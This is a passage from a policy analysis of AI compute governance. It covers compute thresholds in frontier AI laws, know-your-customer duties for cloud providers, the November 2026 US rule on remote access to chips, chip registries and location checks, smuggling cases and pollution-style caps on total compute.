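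Ball also pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. They appeared to do better when given more time to reason. He thought SB 1047, a bill meant for the next generation of frontier models, would probably not have covered o1-preview or o1-mini. Later laws partly address this problem by counting reinforcement learning, but they do not address the extra reasoning time, which adds nothing to the developer's training compute and which any later operator can provide.

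Others complain that thresholds are too low. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill, saying its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*). The arithmetic gives his claim some support. At the rate above, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about five and a half months. Their servers would have cost about $40 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The same chips would take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

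Pistillo and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They call training compute an imperfect measure of risk and want regulators to use a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Crossing it would lead to tests of what the model can do, and the results would determine what happened next. They also want a procedure for updating the threshold.

This is a good reply to Sacks, because a start-up that crosses the line with a harmless model need not face heavy duties for long. It is a weaker reply to Hooker and Ball, because a filter lets regulators correct false alarms but still misses a dangerous model that stays below the line. Supporters can say that such a model will usually resemble a larger one that regulators examined earlier. Ball's example suggests that the smaller model arrives about 18 months later, although matching the larger model's scores on a few tests does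 not prove that it can do everything the larger one could. Frontier rules would then give early warning, and their value would depend on whether governments used the time to prepare.

The provisions for updating thresholds are weak so far. California's legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers and replaced it with annual recommendations from a state agency. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator must review the thresholds every two years but may only raise them. That would protect small firms as compute gets cheaper, but when better algorithms make a dangerous ability possible with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the regulator would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

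### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose regulating frontier developers as companies rather than regulating their individual models. A modern AI product may combine several models with scaffolding, which is software that gives the models tools and organises their work. The product's abilities and risks depend on that scaffolding and on the compute that runs it, so regulators who examine one trained model at a time miss much of what determines them. Duties on the whole company can cover how it secures its systems, what it does with unreleased models and how much inference it runs on them. Regulators also no longer need to decide which operations count as training.

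By 2026, Washington had moved partway toward this approach without a statute. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, at the government's request, first limited a new model's launch to selected partners. In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as effectively turning this practice into law. Officials could manage it informally because they knew which companies to call. Ball had made a similar point about the 2023 order. He considered its threshold a reasonable way to get about four leading companies talking to the government, but a poor basis for anything permanent.

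Legislators have adopted only part of the idea. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text use revenue or spending to decide which developers owe the heavier duties, but a company must first have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, went a little further by counting a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue. In each case the financial test only narrows the group selected by the compute threshold, so it cannot bring in a company that reached dangerous capabilities with less training compute.

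A true company-based rule would fix that for large developers, and it would bring their own inference under supervision. It would deliberately exclude small operators. It would also miss a company that runs models but does not develop them, however large, unless the law counted spending on running them. FRONTIER's definition of development spending covers training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not the cost of serving users. Under the July text, a retail chain that ran a downloaded model on a server in each of 5,000 branches would have no duties as a frontier developer.

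## The case for making compute providers check their customers

Laws on frontier developers don't cover companies that run AI models without training any. But many of those companies rent their hardware, and the provider knows at least who pays the bill. Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) rules therefore want to require compute providers to check their large customers and, in some cases, report them or turn them away.

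In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers. Officials would set a threshold of compute high enough to spare ordinary developers, and adjust it as the technology changed. They would tell providers what records to keep and which customers to report, build up the expertise to run and enforce the scheme, and work with other countries on similar rules. Egan and Heim offered the scheme as a more precise and flexible addition to other proposals, and did not expect it to deal with every risk from AI.

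### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing oversight is weak because governments often depend on what AI companies report about themselves, and companies have growing reasons to conceal things. Compute providers can give governments a second source of information. Other industries already have to check their customers. Airlines must record who their passengers are, verify their identities and sometimes refuse to carry them, and banks do much the same to prevent money laundering.

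Under this proposal, providers would secure their data centres to prevent the theft of model parameters. They would record how much compute each customer uses, to help investigators trace an incident to a real person or company. They would verify customers' identities and some basic facts about their work, such as whether a model has any licence the law requires. They would enforce the rules by restricting or refusing service and, in an extreme case, by shutting down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

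The proposal is meant for very large customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The servers for a site with twenty H100s cost about $800,000, far below that. The proposal treats a developer that owns its data centres as its own provider, so it can't escape the rules by calling its work internal. Services that sell access to a ready-made model are left out, although Heim and colleagues say the same methods could help if regulators wanted to cover them.

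### How a check would work

Suppose a company asks to rent 1,000 H100s for 90 days. The provider first collects the company's name, address and means of payment, and checks them against documents such as its registration. Then it asks who owns the company, because the customer may be a subsidiary or a shell with no business of its own. Ownership matters most when a rule depends on nationality, since a company registered in Singapore can have a parent in Beijing.

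The provider next works out how much compute the customer could use. On Patel and Nishball's figures, an H100 performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day of training, so the rental comes to:

1,000 chips × 90 days × 6 × 10¹⁹ = 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half the EU's threshold for a training run and a twentieth of California's. If the chips ran at their theoretical 8-bit peak the whole time, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold. A provider can therefore calculate only an upper limit from a bill that lists just chips and hours. For a closer estimate, the provider needs data on how much of their peak speed the chips reached.

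The type of workload is harder to establish, but Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to recognise large-scale training from technical data they can already access. Such training keeps hundreds of chips working at a steady rate and constantly exchanging data, whereas inference for the public usually rises and falls with demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it combines training and inference.

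The provider files a report if a customer crosses a threshold. It refuses or stops the job if the customer won't identify itself or lacks a required licence.

Even a provider that does all this may not know what the customer is making. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot currently verify what data went into a model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. They hope that further research on "confidential computing" will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. They also say that methods for classifying workloads still need to work when customers try to disguise what they are doing. They base their case for feasibility on an analysis of what providers could do, which nobody has yet tested on a working scheme.

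### The privacy objection

Customers have good reasons to object. A record of how much compute a company uses, and when, could reveal that the company is preparing a new model, and providers would pass such records to a government. Foreign customers may worry more, since that government would often be the United States. Heim and colleagues recognise that such oversight could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to public bodies.

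Supporters mainly reply that providers already hold most of the information the checks would need. A provider has to know whom to bill and for how much, and it monitors its machines to keep them running. The checks could use this data without opening customers' files. Because they would apply only to the largest workloads, most customers would never notice them.

This reply works better for collecting customer data than for disclosing it to the state. A customer who gives a provider its details for billing has not agreed to share them with the government. Heim and colleagues cite as a precedent the laws that make telecoms companies retain customer data. That precedent is mixed, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive in 2014, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to crime. A KYC scheme for a few very large customers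 would be much easier to defend than one for everybody who rents a GPU, so the reply gets weaker as regulators lower the threshold to include small operators.

### The law before November 2026

The United States came close to adopting a general KYC rule for foreign customers in 2024. That January, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted to include domestic customers who used frontier-scale compute, since a dangerous developer could also be based in the US.

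Executive Order 14110 called for the training reports. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, so the reports lost their legal basis. The identity checks were also based on a January 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

Export law offered another route, but it had a gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company. Guidance from BIS (2026) confirms that this requirement depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so sending chips to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in another country also requires a licence.

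A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy H100s could rent them from a data centre in a third country without one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed that conclusion in 2014.

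The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap by statute. It would extend export controls to "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection (official summary, Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It is still in committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*), as is a companion bill from Senator David McCormick (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

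### The November 2026 rule

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The stated aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

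The rule limits certain companies' access to compute by controlling the chips that supply it. These "covered companies" have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5", which includes China). Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives covered companies a significant amount of compute. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller gains no protection from deliberately failing to ask.

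If a data centre starts serving covered companies only after it has its chips, the duty to get a licence falls on its owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, adds that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will decide applications case by case, as it decided in January to do for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, provided that the seller met certain conditions.

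Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which is the KYC part of the rule. They have to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in a D:5 country or Macau. A foreign data centre cannot tell whether it needs a licence until it knows its customers' ultimate parents, so in practice it has to check even customers the rule doesn't cover.

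However, the check has a narrower purpose than the one Egan and Heim had in mind. It sorts customers by nationality, not by what they are building, so a reckless developer in London would pass it. The rule also doesn't create the checks on domestic customers that Heim and colleagues wanted, because it is aimed at foreign data centres.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt, and BIS considers that they do not pose the same threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the access only for this purpose, and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements. The exemption makes the type of workload a legal question, which is difficult to answer because the same chips can run a recommender one day and a chatbot the next. A provider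 that cannot see the customer's code may have little evidence beyond the customer's word and the pattern of use.

Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that buys new chips every year, but less of one to a small operator that already owns all the chips it wants.

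The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) states that these reports are due monthly. The rule also tightens checks on factories that make or package chips for designers in certain countries, and it formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

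Heim and colleagues thought that oversight of compute providers would depend on many countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to the most permissive ones. The November rule tries to work without other countries' agreement by controlling chips based on US technology wherever they are. BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. EconoTimes reports that China has threatened countermeasures. The approach also doesn't cover a data centre that uses chips made without US technology.

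### 758 chips, or 38 linked sites

The rule defines a significant amount of compute as more than 12,000,000 "aggregate" TPP, which is the chips' individual ratings added together. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre that gives covered companies access to 758 H100s is therefore just over the threshold. At 2024 prices, the servers would cost about $30 million and draw about one megawatt. About 42 of Nvidia's DGX B200 servers would have the same capacity and draw 600 kilowatts. The site test in Executive Order 14110 required reporting only at about 67 times this capacity.

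A developer with 758 H100s would need about six years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is far lower than it would need to be to address frontier training alone. BIS says it is also concerned with compute for running advanced models. Apart from the recommender exemption, the rule counts capacity regardless of how the customer uses it, so unlike the training thresholds, it also covers inference.

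It also adds sites together, so the 12,000,000 can be at a single data centre or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The table below applies this to H100s and assumes that covered companies have access to every chip.

| Arrangement | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
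|---|---|---|
| One site with 20 H100s | 316,640 | No |
| One site with 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | Yes, just |
| 38 linked sites with 20 H100s each | 12,032,320 | Yes |
| 5,000 linked sites with 20 H100s each | 1,583,200,000 | Yes, about 132 times over |
| 5,000 unlinked sites with 20 H100s each | 316,640 at each site | No |

The executive order's test did not add sites together, so it would not have covered any arrangement in the table. The linked-sites test is an improvement, and legislators could use it in rules unrelated to China.

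But the test suits training better than inference. Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, which links them by any reasonable definition, but sites that only run finished copies may not be linked. If a central system sends each request to whichever site is free, the sites are balancing workloads and probably count as linked. If each branch of a company has its own copy and serves only local users, it is much less clear that the sites form a unified whole, even though the company has the same total capacity.

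Morrison Foerster describes linked sites by how they operate and does not mention who owns them. A marketplace that passes customers' jobs to thousands of independently owned machines might therefore count as a set of linked sites, and someone would have to decide whether the marketplace or each owner should apply for the licence. The firm expects the threshold and how sites are added together to be key issues in the public comments. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves covered companies from the rest, so the definition may influence how they build their networks.

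### KYC among small operators

Small operators are easy to check when they rent from a large cloud company. Their models run in a giant data centre, and the provider has a legal department, a billing system and detailed data on its machines. One set of checks at a few such providers could cover a very large number of small customers. Checking is harder when the provider is also small, or when there is no provider.

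Resellers put a second company between the owner of the chips and the person who uses them. A data centre might rent a block of servers to a reseller, which rents single machines to hundreds of others, and the data centre's records would show one customer. The law can cover these arrangements, as the November rule does for indirect access, and the 2024 proposal would have made US providers accountable for their foreign resellers. But the data centre learns only what the reseller passes on, and a reseller with a handful of staff may keep little more than a record of payment. The argument that providers already hold the necessary data is therefore much less convincing for resold compute than for the largest clouds.

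Short rentals are a problem for KYC because they use so little compute. On the training figures above, twenty H100s can perform about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations in a day, roughly an eighty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in American law. No threshold designed for frontier developers would include such a rental, yet it may be enough for someone who only wants to run a model. Ansari's complaint that KYC suits large customers with long jobs fully applies here. If regulators lowered the threshold far enough to include these rentals, providers would have to check students and small businesses, and each check would cost a lot relative to the sale.

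A customer may also use several providers, often for ordinary reasons such as price or reliability. Each provider sees only its own share of the work and may have no reason to report it. The November rule counts linked sites together, but sharing a customer does not by itself link two unrelated data centres. Only someone with records from all the providers could calculate the customer's total. A central register would make this possible, but it would have to include rentals too small to matter individually, so it would hold information about many people whose activity is of no interest to a regulator.

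The largest gap is operators that own their machines. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server has no compute provider to check it. Heim and colleagues deal with this for big developers by treating them as their own providers. Under the same approach, a hospital would have to report on itself, much as a small discharger does when it files a short notice under a general water permit. That would lose the main advantage of KYC, which is that the information comes from someone other than the operator under scrutiny.

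KYC therefore covers small operators only while they rent compute. If the 5,000 small sites belong to 5,000 businesses that use their own servers, the last company that had them as customers is the one that sold them the hardware. A regulator trying to locate those machines would have to start with the sale of the chips.

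## The case for tracking the chips

If officials can't find small sites from outside, they could follow the hardware those sites need. Supporters of chip tracking want governments to record each accelerator when it leaves the factory and keep the record current until someone scraps the chip. There are far fewer manufacturers to monitor than operators, who may number in the thousands. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add to the bottlenecks that Sastry and colleagues listed, pointing out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, a key component of AI accelerators.

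In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining a chip registry with custody records, customer checks and licences that a chip needs to keep running. They argue that the regime needs tracking, technical limits and legal powers, and is likely to fail if any one of them is missing.

### Pollution rules for products

Pollution law offers a precedent for regulating a product instead of its users. The United States had more than 100 million cars in the 1970s, and no agency could have supervised what each driver burned. The EPA limited the lead that refineries could put in petrol. It issued the first limits in 1973 and cut the allowance by about 90% in 1985. In national health surveys, Americans' average blood lead level fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–80 to 2.8 in 1988–91. Food companies also stopped using lead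 solder in cans during this period, but the reduction of lead in petrol was probably the main cause.

Drivers could get around the policy while garages sold both kinds of fuel. Some put the cheaper leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded, which ruined the catalytic converters.

Engine standards also apply to manufacturers, who must show that an engine meets the limits before they sell it. New American cars emit about 99% less of most exhaust pollutants than 1960s models. But older cars stay on the road for years, and a manufacturer can cheat. Volkswagen sold nearly 500,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that fully switched on the pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

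Chip tracking would face similar problems with old stock and cheating, and it lacks one advantage of the lead rules. Lead does harm in any car, so a refinery can prevent that harm by leaving it out, but the harm from an accelerator depends on how it is used.

### A register of owners

In an ownership registry, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer. Anyone who resold the chip would add the new owner's name and address. If a chip went missing, officials could question the last recorded owner.

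Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards superintelligent AI. Their draft treaty would create a strict register of clusters above a certain size. Countries would update it every 90 days with the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections. They would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not report a server as scrapped and keep using it.

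Inspectors would not have to check every chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from the research organisation RAND, suggest following a random sample from manufacture to destruction. Suppose inspectors visit 300 of the 5,000 small sites, and 50 of the 5,000 have secretly sold their chips. The chance of finding at least one of those 50 is:

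1 − (1 − 300/5,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

If only one site has sold its chips, sampling has a 6% chance of catching it. Sampling is therefore a poor safeguard when a single site could do serious damage. It works well against someone gathering thousands of chips, which is the danger Baker and colleagues have in mind, and they suggest that users of small quantities could be exempt.

### Location checks based on signal delay

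A registry entry is only a claim about where a chip is, and a location check can test that claim. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so:

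maximum distance in kilometres = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. Someone cheating can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it appear nearer because they can't speed up the signal.

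Locating a chip by how quickly it replies suits export controls, where officials mainly need to know which country the chip is in. The method is much less useful for finding a chip within a country. Even a perfect one-millisecond reply only places the chip within 100 kilometres of the server that timed it, and ordinary network delays widen that radius. A British regulator might confirm that a server was somewhere in the north of England, but would still need the register or a visit to find the building.

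### Licences that run out

A time-limited licence would give the regulator some control over the chip itself. The manufacturer would build in a meter and a way to check the regulator's digital signature. Each licence would let one specific chip run for a set number of days or operations. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new licence. Engineers call this offline licensing, because the owner can load the licence as a file without connecting the chip to the internet.

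If chip licences expired, owners would have to apply to the authority to renew them, so it would not have to track down thousands of owners itself. A smuggled chip would lose its value within months, and a thief would have little reason to steal one.

A licence does not by itself control what the chip does, so a fraudster with a registered company could renew one as easily as a hospital could. Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious design in which the chip also produces signed records of the models and data it has used, and receives a new licence only if those records comply with the rules. Parts of this technology exist, but identifying deliberately disguised models or data is still an unsolved problem.

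The power to withhold a licence could also do great harm. An official, or a hacker with the signing key, could shut down every hospital that relied on licensed chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. For treaties, they describe a weaker arrangement in which a country issues its own licences while foreign inspectors monitor how many it grants. The inspectors could spot hidden chips but could not switch anything off.

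### Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². To enforce these limits, the treaty would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor, which goes well beyond registration. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At half their peak 8-bit speed, those 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

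A site with 20 H100s is above the threshold and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 months on the same assumptions. One DGX B200 server, at about 18 H100-equivalents, is also above it. The treaty would therefore cover all 5,000 small sites, but in practice it would reverse the spread of AI computing to such sites, because most would not keep their chips on the premises. Under the draft, countries are not to keep chips in more places than inspectors can monitor, and owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents are expected to move them into larger facilities. A hospital would still own its chips and could run permitted models on them remotely.

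An owner might respond by putting ten chips in each of two offices. The treaty forbids splitting clusters to escape the rule, and it counts separate chips together if a network lets them work on the same task. But offices that served only their own users might not count as linked, as under the November export rule.

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s is also exempt, and its 1.28 terabytes of memory could hold the 4-bit version of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. The threshold slows training but still allows people to run a very large model. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan targets training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

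They also rate the methods a country's own authorities could use to find clusters of different sizes. A dash means they give no rating.

| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
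| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | – | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Somewhat useful | – | – |
| Tracking through chip software | – | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Paying owners to store or give up chips | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| Sting operations | – | Very useful | Very useful |
| When registration would happen | Day 1 | Day 100 | Year 2 |

These ratings weaken the central argument for tracking. Sales records are supposed to lead officials to sites they can't see, yet Scher and colleagues consider them only somewhat useful for small clusters. Mandatory reporting gets the top rating at every size, but it relies on owners to come forward. The treaty's timetable is also optimistic. It gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters, but the table puts clusters of 16 in the second year.

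### What Congress and Nvidia have done so far

The main American proposal, the Chip Security Act, is much narrower. It would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that could reveal whether someone had diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, lists inspections, company statements and location signals among the options. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, and the Senate is considering including the Act in its annual defence bill.

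The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after enactment to impose it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman objects that the text allows "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips before the inspectors arrived. She wants inspections to be random or on very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. A bigger gap for small operators is that the bill covers only chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so a law firm in Ohio could buy 20 accelerators without any tracking.

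The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would give people who report chip smuggling a share of any resulting fines. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to pass three export-control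 measures by the end of the year. They include the AI Overwatch Act, which covers sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

Nvidia already offers a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that it estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delay. On 30 November, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for newer cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs, known as "neoclouds". *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that BIS audits use its records.

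Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the tool covers the equivalent of less than 3% of that year's shipments. The new requirement also leaves out businesses that buy a server for their own use.

### What the smuggling cases show

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

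In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. At 2024 prices, that sum would buy servers with about 62,000 H100s, enough for 3,000 of the small sites. In a case the department announced in December 2025, prosecutors said smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. A serial number that can be verified from the chip itself would be much harder to replace than a label.

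Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, shows how paperwork can mislead. McGuire, drawing on reporting by the New York Times, says it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company took ownership of it. Three weeks before the transfer, Washington had barred sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China. Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers needed no licence because on paper it was a Singapore company. Huang testified that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

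Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. A register that required approval for each resale could have stopped those later deliveries. It would have done less to stop the earlier ones, because the register would have listed a legitimate-looking owner in Singapore. The few chipmakers know their first buyers, but the chips may then pass through distributors, server makers and shell companies, any of which can leave a gap in the ownership record.

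Someone also has to investigate the gaps. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. An agency that struggles to check a few large data centres abroad could not check thousands of small sites without many more inspectors or much more automation.

### Chips outside the system

Many chips have already left the factory without any tracking. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total, so they reject the answer supporters could give, that newer chips will soon make up most of the world's compute. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even 100,000 would be enough to fill all 5,000 small sites.

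Governments could deal with chips already in use by searching past sales records, buying old chips from their owners, or adding tracking through software updates. Owners can refuse the updates, although manufacturers could bundle tracking with security fixes that most people want. Chips also typically stay in use for only a few years, so the problem would shrink as old chips were replaced, as it did with old cars, provided the new chips made evasion harder.

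Consumer hardware is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a regulator would have to cut the 16-chip threshold to about five chips after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half to keep covering models of the same ability. After that, the threshold would have to cover gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They would instead ban the research that makes training more efficient, so their case for tracking chips depends on a far more controversial policy.

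Like the November rule, American tracking rules would miss chips made without American technology. China has an emerging AI chip industry, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want it to help lead the treaty. If the United States acted alone, it could make the problem worse, because foreign buyers might come to prefer chips without trackers. The industry association fears lost exports, according to Sputnik. Three security companies replied in a letter to congressional leaders that reliable checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales, but the companies develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

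### Security flaws and surveillance

Tracking and licensing both fail if an owner can break the chip's protections. Anyone who copied a chip's secret key could make another machine answer location checks in the chip's place. Baker and colleagues found that the security record of commercial chips was "mixed at best". In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that held a high certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

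For this reason, Baker and colleagues don't want governments to rely on chips alone. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- devices that sample the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Someone hiding a large project would have to defeat every layer. But the system is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and several layers are weak at a site with 20 chips. A law firm may have only one employee who understands its server, which leaves few potential whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to watch the firm, and few regulators would install sensors in its basement. A small site would therefore depend mainly on the chip's own security, the least proven layer. However, most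 small operators have neither the skill nor the motive to attack a chip. Scher and colleagues expect software tracking to work much better against private owners than against governments.

Even if the technology worked, it would give governments new ways to watch people. Scher and colleagues admit that parts of their plan could help an authoritarian government, but argue that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That reply will persuade only people who already expect such a race to end badly. Baker and colleagues make the more practical argument that records of who owns chips reveal much less than records of what the chips do. A government could limit its register to owners, addresses and numbers of chips and still add up the country's total compute, which is impossible with Epoch AI's partial database.

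## The case for capping the total

Rules on developers, compute providers and chips all require the regulator to find the people or companies they apply to. Pollution economists have studied how to regulate farm runoff when the regulator can measure pollution only for the lake as a whole. One answer is to charge every farm based on that measurement. Another is to set a limit on total pollution in advance, issue permits that add up to it and let the holders trade them. Two proposals in early 2026 applied the permit idea to AI compute.

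### A charge on the shared total

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, compared the regulator's position to that of an employer who cannot watch the staff work and sees only the results, which also depend on luck. Her solution, which economists usually cite from the 1988 journal version, charges every polluter by the same formula:

payment = rate × (measured total − target)

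In the simplest case, the rate equals the damage done by one more unit of pollution. If the total falls below the target, every polluter receives money instead of paying.

Suppose three farms each send 20 kilograms of phosphorus a year into a lake, and each kilogram does $10 of damage. Each farm could cut its runoff by 10 kilograms, which would cost farm A $40, farm B $80 and farm C $140. Each cut would prevent $100 of damage, so only A and B should make it. The regulator therefore sets a target of 40 kilograms a year and a rate of $10 per kilogram.

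| Farms that cut | Measured total | Each farm pays | Government collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 kg | $200 | $600 |
| A | 50 kg | $100 | $300 |
| A and B | 40 kg | $0 | $0 |
| A, B and C | 30 kg | −$100 | −$300 |

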